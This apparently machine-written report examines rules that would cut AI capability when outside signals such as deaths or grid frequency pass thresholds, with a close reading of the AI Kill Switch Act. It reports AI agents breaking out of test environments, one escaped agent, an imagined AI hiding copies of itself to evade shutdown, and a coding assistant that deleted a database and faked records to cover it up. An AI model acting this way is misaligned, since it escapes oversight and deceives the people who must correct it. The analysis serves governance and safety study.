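# Reducing AI Capability Automatically When Outside Signals Indicate a Catastrophe

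## What it means to tie an AI system's capability to outside signals

A rule that ties an AI system's capability to outside signals reduces what the system can do when a measurement of the outside world passes a set level. The measurement might be a count of deaths, the frequency of a power grid or a stock market index. The reduction might be slower output, the loss of internet access, or a full shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists three older systems that work this way: the American rule that halts stock trading when prices fall too fast, the standards that disconnect parts of a power grid when its frequency moves outside its normal range, and the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe operating range.

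Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about how to stop an AI system, usually with what is called a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes kill switches as tools for rapidly shutting down processes that an organization believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. Somebody still has to decide when to use the switch. An outside-signal rule makes that decision in advance by setting a numerical threshold for the signal.

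### The five parts

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot from a data center adopts a policy of switching the chatbot to an older, weaker model if the frequency of the regional power grid falls below a set value.

The indicator is the quantity measured, here grid frequency. North American grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency drops when customers draw more power than the stations supply. The company uses frequency as a proxy for whether the region's electricity supply is failing, which is harder to measure.

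The data source is where the company gets the frequency, which could be the grid operator's feed or a meter in its own building. The feed can break down or carry false figures, and the meter belongs to the company that the rule restrains. The policy also has to cover what happens when no signal arrives. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviews Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests sending each data-center chip a signal every minute and having the chip stop working if the signal doesn't arrive. Engineers call this a dead-man switch. Gruetzemacher likewise wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if it is compromised. Disconnecting by default protects against sabotage of the feed, but it also causes an outage whenever the feed fails by accident.

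The trigger rule is the written condition, such as "below 59.5 hertz for ten seconds" (illustrative figures). The duration matters as much as the threshold, because without it a momentary dip would set off the response.

The capability reduction that follows need not be a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Switching to a weaker model is already a working technique. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automatic filters diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. In the grid example, the state of the world, rather than the content of a request, would trigger the switch.

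The reset is the procedure for returning to normal. The company might require the frequency to stay above 59.9 hertz for half an hour and an engineer to confirm that the feed is sound. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Resuming can take far longer than stopping. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide only on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass that had worried officials.

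### Harm, behavior and test scores

Some indicators, such as grid frequency, track harm in the world or something close to it. A trigger can instead be based on the AI system's own behavior, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network, or on its scores on evaluators' tests of what it can do.

Company safety frameworks explain when developers will add safeguards or hold a model back. They have mostly relied on test scores and model behavior. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces these frameworks to the policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which matched levels of capability with required protections. Eleven other companies followed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists capability thresholds first among their shared components.

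The newer versions keep this design. The April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches those levels. Crossing an alert threshold leads to an assessment and a response plan. If the assessors conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold itself. Google also considers past harmful events when making decisions about deployment, but only as one factor among several.

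OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts among severe harms a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI uses these thresholds to define which risks to study, and nobody compares a running tally with them. The company assigns a model's risk tier based on evaluations and what it calls a holistic judgment of the evidence. News reports and notices from regulators, which are about as close as the document comes to outside signals, can start an incident investigation, and staff then decide what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a companion document from 2025, the company's leadership can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations. OpenAI began rewriting that document in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

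Behavioral triggers are most developed inside the AI laboratories. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring, from probes of a model's internal activity, through AI reviewers and investigators, to human responders. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a companion system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts output if the control system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November safety measures, describes a fully automatic rule that stops a training job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. That rule has most of the five parts, but it responds to the model's behavior, regardless of whether anyone outside has been harmed.

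So far as published laws and company frameworks show, no deployed AI system operates under an outside-signal rule as of early December 2026. In Perez's survey, the closest available to a complete count, only seven of the forty instruments contain binding requirements about stopping at all. Perez also found no leading developer's framework that provides for halting a model already in service. Perez then had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. A loose exception is that an AI service may slow or fail when a grid operator cuts power to a data center in an emergency, but the operator does this because the data center is a large electricity customer, and would do the same to a steelworks.

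### Timing, discretion, error and cause

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Google's alert thresholds are intended as leading indicators, while a death count is a lagging one. Grid frequency can be either, depending on the harm, because it falls before a blackout but after whatever knocked the power stations out. Leading indicators leave time to act, but they require a correct theory of how the harm will come about, whereas a death count requires much less theory.

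Action can be automatic or discretionary. Most of the dramatic steps of 2026 were discretionary. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early test evidence about an upcoming model's hacking ability as reasons for the company's more cautious pace. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on November 30. In both cases, executives weighed the evidence and could have chosen otherwise. Gruetzemacher would match the approach to the kind of emergency, using automatic circuit breakers with a quick reset for accidents in which interacting systems spiral out of control, because the trouble ends once the connections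 between them are cut. For an AI system that is deliberately working to escape control, Gruetzemacher prefers steps that officials authorize one by one and keep in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

With both kinds of action, the trigger can fire when the event it is meant to catch has not happened (a false positive) or fail to fire when it has (a false negative). Suppose the company wrote its grid rule to catch AI-driven attacks on the power supply. A heat wave that overloaded the grid would produce a false positive, and customers would get a worse chatbot for no reason. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network would produce a false negative because it would not affect the grid's frequency. Lowering the threshold to 59.3 hertz would mean fewer false positives but more false negatives. When the event is rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it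 sounds, as calculations for nuclear warning systems show. Errors also do more harm when the response is larger. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, since a false positive could itself be a catastrophe, but makes an exception for extreme thresholds in cases where people may have lost the ability to act.

Whether the trigger was wrong to fire during the heat wave depends on what the rule is for. If the company wants its most capable model out of use whenever the grid is in trouble, the trigger worked correctly. Some triggers require attribution, which means establishing that a particular AI system caused the harm an indicator shows, while others fire whatever the cause. Feldgoise and colleagues list the origin of an incident first among the questions that someone ordering a shutdown may have to answer. Finding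 the origin can take time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule requiring attribution could not have fired during those four days. A rule that didn't require it could have fired at once, but it would have had to restrict every AI system in its scope, nearly all of which had no part in the intrusion.

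*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends fail-safe mechanisms on stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure set off by AI does not cascade. These mechanisms protect the infrastructure without anyone having to identify the AI system at fault, but they leave that system running.

### The case for outside signals, and the first objection

The argument for watching outside signals starts from how little developers can verify about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and may more often be aware that they are being tested. In a February 2026 addition to the history of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and that doing so took more subjective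 judgment than it would like. Perez warns that an AI agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. People can see deaths and power failures without knowing what is happening inside a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can see inside it and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. An outside-signal rule is a safeguard for cases where developers cannot see inside a model well and are unwilling to hold it back.

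The argument also depends on whether people are willing to shut a system down. Nitzberg told Hall that people might have to decide on a shutdown before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, added that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because stopping a system loses them money and competitive position. Delay happens even when the hazard is obvious and waiting hurts only the company. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent escaped from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A rule fixed in advance lets people settle whether to act before an emergency instead of during one.

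Tying capability to outside signals protects against delay only if the rule stays fixed. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. GovAI, in assessing the latest overhaul, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. A threshold that its owner can quickly rewrite offers weak protection, so much depends on who can amend it.

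The first objection is that the signal may come after the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the idea that people can simply switch off a dangerous system: they notice the danger in time, they can trace it to components within reach, and the interruption does not create a worse hazard. By the time a death count rises, the first assumption may already have failed. Other people and machines may have acted on the system's output, and turning off the system does not recall that output. The objection is weaker for harms that build up over days or weeks, because a late stop still spares the later victims. It is strongest when the harm is fast or when the system finishes its work before anyone is hurt. Suppose the chatbot had helped someone write malicious software that disables power stations. The grid frequency would fall and the rule would move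 the company's customers to an older model, as written, but the malicious software would keep running on other people's machines.

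## The AI Kill Switch Act and its thresholds of deaths and damage

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or stop its AI system once the system's unintended conduct had killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Crossing either threshold would not restrict the system automatically, because the secretary would decide whether to give the order.

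Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists twelve cosponsors as of October 19, two of them Republicans. If this Congress ends without passing the bill, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

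In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September, which would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it on September 16 (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which agrees with Paul, reports that he cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had told the Associated Press that week that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment."

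### Who is covered, and for what

Lieu's office posted a draft, dated July 13, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). PolicyRisk's summary of the bill as introduced ten days later gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines.

The draft bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach that figure, but that the bill goes further than state laws by including firms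 that build products on someone else's model.

The revenue test leaves gaps. A laboratory that began selling its first powerful model this year would be exempt until next year, however dangerous the model was. A developer that only published its model for others to download would probably be exempt too, since it would not be running a service. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that would administer the law, could close such gaps when it revises both definitions, which the draft requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

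Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident," provided they happen outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
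- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and getting access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Only the second of these is an outside signal. The other three concern the system's behavior and can occur without anyone being hurt.

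The fourth is so broad that the harm threshold would rarely matter. An AI agent that killed ten people while pursuing a goal of its own would have met the loss-of-control definition before the first death. The death count matters mainly for accidents in which the system was pursuing its operator's goal but did so badly.

The harm threshold requires that the system's conduct "causes" the harm, so somebody has to establish attribution before any deaths or damage can count toward it. The conduct must also be unintended, and it is unclear how that applies when a criminal asks a model for help and gets it. The developer did not intend the crime, but the model may have answered the request as its training led it to. The draft does not require that the ten deaths occur within a set period or come from one event. Read literally, it could cover deaths scattered over several years, such as suicides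 that families blame on a chatbot, if officials concluded that the chatbot had caused them.

Incidents would probably cross the damage threshold more often than the death threshold. Faulty software that grounded a large airline for a few days could cause $100 million in damage without injuring anyone.

### One incident followed through the procedure

Suppose a company covered by the bill sells an AI agent that sets the chlorine dose at small-town waterworks. After a faulty update, the agent misreads a sensor and adds too little chlorine, and bacteria spread through the pipes of three towns. The agent is still operating to keep the water safe and conceals nothing, so only the harm threshold applies.

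The tenth person dies on day 12. Health officials trace the outbreak to the water on day 16, and on day 25 the waterworks' engineers trace it to the agent and tell the company. The company then has 15 days to report to the Homeland Security Secretary. Because the 15 days start when the company "becomes aware" of the incident, it has a reason to delay finding out. If it takes the full 15 days, the report arrives on day 40, four weeks after the tenth death.

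The draft does not require the secretary to wait for the report. The secretary can subpoena documents and testimony through CISA's director, and can rely on news reports or a call from a state health department. Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The draft sets no deadline for that determination. In the waterworks case, the secretary would have to conclude that the agent, rather than the sensor or the pipes, caused at least ten of the deaths.

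The secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The listed options are stopping inference (running the model to produce output), ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. By day 40 the towns would surely have gone back to dosing by hand, so a proportionate order might suspend the agent at all the other waterworks without affecting the company's other customers.

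The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where it can, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order. A company that defies the order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the technology for the smallest company the bill covers, but a much smaller share of that revenue for the largest AI companies.

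The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The draft has no provision for ending the order. It sets no expiry date for the order, no test the company could pass to have it lifted, and no duty on the secretary to review it after the petition fails. Perez's survey found the same gap in other AI governance instruments. Even if the waterworks company fixed the sensor fault in an afternoon, it would have no procedure for getting its agent back into service.

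Nothing in this sequence happens automatically. A stock exchange must halt trading when a threshold is reached, but the thresholds in H.R. 9917 only determine when the secretary may act. If there are fewer than ten deaths, less than $100 million in damage, and none of the three kinds of misbehavior, the secretary has no emergency power under the bill. Above those thresholds, the secretary may still choose not to act. The rule therefore protects companies from hasty government action but does little to prevent government delay.

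### Acting on harm and acting on risk

The emergency power requires that an incident "has occurred," so one objection to the bill is that deaths come too late as a signal. The draft partly addresses this objection, because CISA must consider, when it writes its rules, whether to require companies to be able to respond in steps whenever there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident. The steps include slowing the model's output, cutting its computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

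This preventive part is much weaker than the emergency part, because CISA has to consider it but may decide against it. If CISA adopted it, the company would have to be able to take such steps, but the draft does not settle who would decide that a risk was credible or whether a company could refuse to act on it.

The sponsors have described the bill as if its two parts were one. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu wrote that the secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk," and that the government would shut a model down only if restricting it first was not enough. The emergency clause does not cover a model that merely poses a risk. It also does not require the secretary to try restriction first, although the word "proportionate" suggests that the secretary should.

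A better reply to the objection is that the Act also lists behavioral incidents. If a model disables its monitoring software, that is a covered incident, and the secretary can act before anyone dies. But this trigger is not an outside signal. It depends on someone noticing what the model did, usually the company that runs it, and outside signals were supposed to avoid that dependence.

Attribution raises a similar problem. Asked who would be liable if a business customized a vendor's model and the result did harm, Bhargava told TechTarget that showing direct causation is "very complicated" because one has to examine the model, the data, the company's governance and how they interacted. Courts can spend years on that work, but the secretary would have to issue an emergency order much sooner, and the sponsors have not explained how confident the secretary would need to be about the cause. They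 address this point mainly by requiring companies to report incidents and preserve records, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), justified as a way to learn from failures. However, the duty to preserve weights and records begins only with the order, after the secretary has made the determination.

Moran has a second bill with a shorter deadline. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, describes Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. In the waterworks example, a seven-day limit would move the report from day 40 to day 32, still almost three weeks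 after the tenth death.

### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and their announcement cited the break-in as a reason for it. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, so the break-in cannot have prompted the draft. This may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

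Nobody died, and Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached only a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, so the incident would not meet the harm threshold. The agents' conduct looks more like a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise in a closed environment, and they left that environment to look for the answers on another company's servers. But the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers only conduct "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation."

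OpenAI's lawyers could argue from this that the whole episode was a test. The government's lawyers could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment," and that the agents left that environment when they reached the open internet. I find the government's reading more natural, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test, but the draft does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers what happened.

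It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, and a court might decide either way. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill is aimed at systems offered to third parties, while one of the models in the break-in was unreleased. An unreleased model could meet the draft's definition of a covered system, which mentions only development cost, but the definition of a covered company refers to making "such technology" available to others.

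The exclusion matters in other cases too. According to Lieu's website, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations after the break-in and found three more incidents in which Claude models had accessed outside companies' systems without authorization. Those incidents also began as tests. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

The other episode the sponsors cite, the government's June 12 order against Anthropic's two newest models, fits the bill's criteria no better. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The model had not pursued a goal of its own or concealed anything, and no one had attributed any deaths to it. It is hard to see which of the draft's covered incidents had occurred, so the secretary would probably have had no emergency power to use.

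### What other laws attach to a number of deaths

Legislators have chosen very different thresholds, and have mostly used them to require documents and reports. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks. The threshold for reporting is much lower. If a developer loses control of a model and this causes even one injury, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As enacted, SB 53 gave the state no power to order a shutdown.

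New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law, though it allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act also sets a low threshold for reporting. A "serious incident" includes a single death caused "directly or indirectly" by an AI system, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have ten days to report a death and two days to report such a disruption. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include having the system withdrawn from the market. This deadline makes the Act closer to an automatic trigger than anything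 in the American laws, but officials still choose the measure.

H.R. 9917 attaches the harshest consequence to fairly low thresholds. Its threshold of ten deaths is a fifth of California's, and its threshold of $100 million in damage is a tenth. The sponsors can set them this low because the secretary can decline to act when they are met. An automatic rule set at ten deaths would have to shut down a widely used model after a single bus crash that killed ten people, if software had caused it, so a legislator who wanted such a rule would probably start from a much higher number.

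### Who may order a shutdown

The American government has already taken powerful AI models off the market without using any of these thresholds. Its June order to Anthropic used export control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it.

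Lieu uses the same episode to answer people who think the government has the tools it needs. Lieu wrote that officials had to improvise, with no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Lieu also compares the bill to food and car recalls, and cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. The poll is stronger evidence for the requirement on companies than for giving the Homeland Security Secretary the power to order a shutdown, which is the part critics attack.

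*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) makes the criticism most bluntly, under a headline warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim." The draft guards against this with required consultation, a limited list of incidents, a report to Congress and court review, but these checks are weaker than they look. The officials whom the secretary consults have no veto. If a company petitions against the secretary's order, the secretary judges the petition and can reject it by not replying. The loss-of-control definition would also let a secretary who disliked a company find some occasion on which its model had pursued a goal nobody intended, since AI agents do this often and mostly harmlessly. The ten-death threshold would be a real restraint on abuse if it were the only trigger, but a secretary looking for a pretext could use one of the other three kinds of incident instead.

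Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill switch proposals in general leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the secretary as the person who would give the order, but it lets the secretary judge what would be proportionate to shut off.

Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), lawyers and technologists argue that a mandatory switch would create new risks for the infrastructure the economy depends on, and that regulators should focus on testing, security and resilience. Their concern is reasonable, because anyone who stole control of a switch on a model that hospitals and banks rely on could cause an outage without having to defeat the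 model. Even a justified order could do similar damage if those users had no backup. The draft requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules for companies, but it does not repeat that requirement in the clause on emergency orders, which the secretary would be issuing in a hurry.

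## Proposals for automatic AI circuit breakers and lists of warning signs

Gruetzemacher's plan, published in May 2026, is meant for emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly. It includes automatic circuit breakers for accidents and step-by-step official action against adversarial AI systems.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher sorts emergencies into three classes by how much disruption they justify, with separate measures for each kind.

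| Class | Justified disruption | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one data center | Automated kill switches, isolated environments, limits on the speed of automated decisions, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, deploying other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Splitting up or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, coordinated international action |
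| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production, at the price of catastrophic damage |

Gruetzemacher defines circuit breakers as automatic, but few of those in the table are. Above class 0, most are powers that officials would hold in reserve. A speed limit inside a data center can take effect without anyone deciding to apply it, but a regulator has to order an emergency shutdown, and several regulators have to order one that spans several countries.

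Gruetzemacher does not tie these breakers to a particular indicator, but suggests that class 1 or class 2 measures are justified once the damage to society from the AI incident is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. For example, if disconnecting a cloud company's regional data centers would cost $2 billion, the threshold would be about $2 billion in damage from the incident.

This resembles the standard answer to the ski-rental problem in computer science. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last should rent skis until the rent paid equals the price of a pair, and then buy. In the cloud example, if the incident ends by itself before damage reaches $2 billion, the only cost is the damage. If it continues, the damage and the disconnection cost $2 billion each, which is twice the cost of disconnecting at once. The total is therefore never more than double the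 lowest possible cost. That holds only if the damage builds up gradually, someone measures it as it grows, and the disconnection stops it. An incident that killed a million people in an hour would pass the threshold before anyone could measure the damage.

The plan also depends on someone knowing which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the plan and acknowledges that it does not explain how to tell the kinds apart. This could be hard. In one of the plan's scenarios, AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure start to reinforce one another's behavior, and the result looks like an attack even though no system intended one. In another, an AI system has just escaped and for a short time still depends on computers that people can find and switch off, so time spent on diagnosis would use up the best chance of containing it.

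The Hugging Face break-in suggests that nobody could make the distinction in time. Four days later, OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source, but the question remained open. The agents had deliberately evaded a restriction by leaving the test environment, but apparently did so to carry out their assigned task, so officials could reasonably have classified it either way.

A quick reset lets an adversary back in if officials mistake the attack for an accident. When they mistake an accident for an attack, the failure spreads while they wait for authorization, and the outage lasts longer than it needs to. A fast, reversible first step for both kinds of event would avoid much of this harm, because investigators could wait until the reset to determine intent. Gruetzemacher recommends a similar design, in which systems restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" until someone has verified that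 the threat is gone.

Even then, an AI system could fool the investigators. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. The program revives the system when reports show that the authorities are relaxing their measures.

The accidental category includes cases where people slowly lose control because they forget how to run things without AI. This could take years, so a circuit breaker would have no sudden change to respond to.

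*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later copy of a plan written for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, divides an AI kill switch into detection, alarm and response. Regulators would monitor AI development, raise the alarm if they judged the risk unacceptable, and then halt the development or withdraw the model. Nothing in the scheme is automatic, and it doesn't specify how regulators would measure the risk. But the government would test how fast people can act by holding a drill every few months, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes in response to a simulated wave of cyberattacks.

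When to act was still an open question in 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed about 400 questions for other researchers, including when to press an "Off Switch" for AI, how to balance false positives against false negatives, and how circuit breakers on stock markets and power grids could stop cascading failures. Barnett and Scher thought that people inside government were best placed to work on the circuit breakers, since outsiders lack access to the systems involved. They also argued that the decision to press the switch must rest on forecasts because humanity loses if it acts too late, which is a reason not to wait for any indicator of harm.

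### Signs in the AI system and signs in the world

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has published a list of what to watch for before control is lost. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who listed the preparations an enemy would make for an attack, such as massing equipment, and then looked for evidence of them. The AI version has seven warning signs:

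- Scheming: the system pursues a goal of its own while appearing to do what people want.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable users or settings where supervision is weak.
- Deception: it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- Self-preservation: it avoids being shut down, corrected or replaced.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it obtains access, tools or human help beyond what it is allowed.
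- Goal misgeneralization: it has learned a goal that produced good results in training but is not the intended one, and fails in new situations.
- Drift: its safe behavior gradually wears away during use.

All seven of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' "indicators" describe the AI system's behavior rather than conditions in the outside world. Unauthorized resource acquisition comes closest to an outside signal, because a cloud company or network operator might notice unexpected connections or large data transfers without access to the model. Most of the others show up in tests, conversation records or the model's written reasoning, which the developer usually controls.

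The list came out of four closed-door meetings between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts. The institute also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two simulated crises. This is a sensible way to collect expert opinion, but it can't show that the signs predict anything. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can check this list against past cases the way military analysts could check theirs against past wars.

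Real-world harm is a criterion only in the six warning levels that accompany the list. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. The signs appear only in research at Level 1, in isolated incidents with deployed products at Level 2, and in a consistent pattern of such incidents at Level 3. Measurable harm first appears at Level 4. At Level 5, the harm is large-scale and attempts to correct the system fail. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain the problem after it is detected.

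The levels would also be hard to turn into a trigger rule. The institute describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done. The institute counts three warning signs in this case. Its description of Level 4, the second-highest level, lists widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but does not make clear whether all of these are necessary. If one is enough, this case put the world at Level 4 in 2025, but if all are necessary, the world may not have reached it. Experts could debate such cases individually, but an automatic rule would need an answer in advance, and a numerical threshold for "measurable harm."

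Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, do quantify harm. They searched 130 publications for scenarios of lost control and found 12 described concretely enough to estimate the economic cost, which ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. To separate serious events from "deviations," they used a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. Under that assessment, a cyberattack on data was a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, which is also the damage threshold in H.R. 9917.

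The cost of a disaster can be measured without knowing whether an AI system intended harm. Stix and colleagues expect that a loss of control could result from ordinary malfunctions as well as from AI systems with the wrong goals, and a closed port loses the same amount of money either way. The $1.4 billion threshold works for sorting scenarios, its intended purpose, but it would be a slow trigger because economists usually take weeks or months to estimate a disaster's cost and then revise their figures.

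### Speed and silence as triggers

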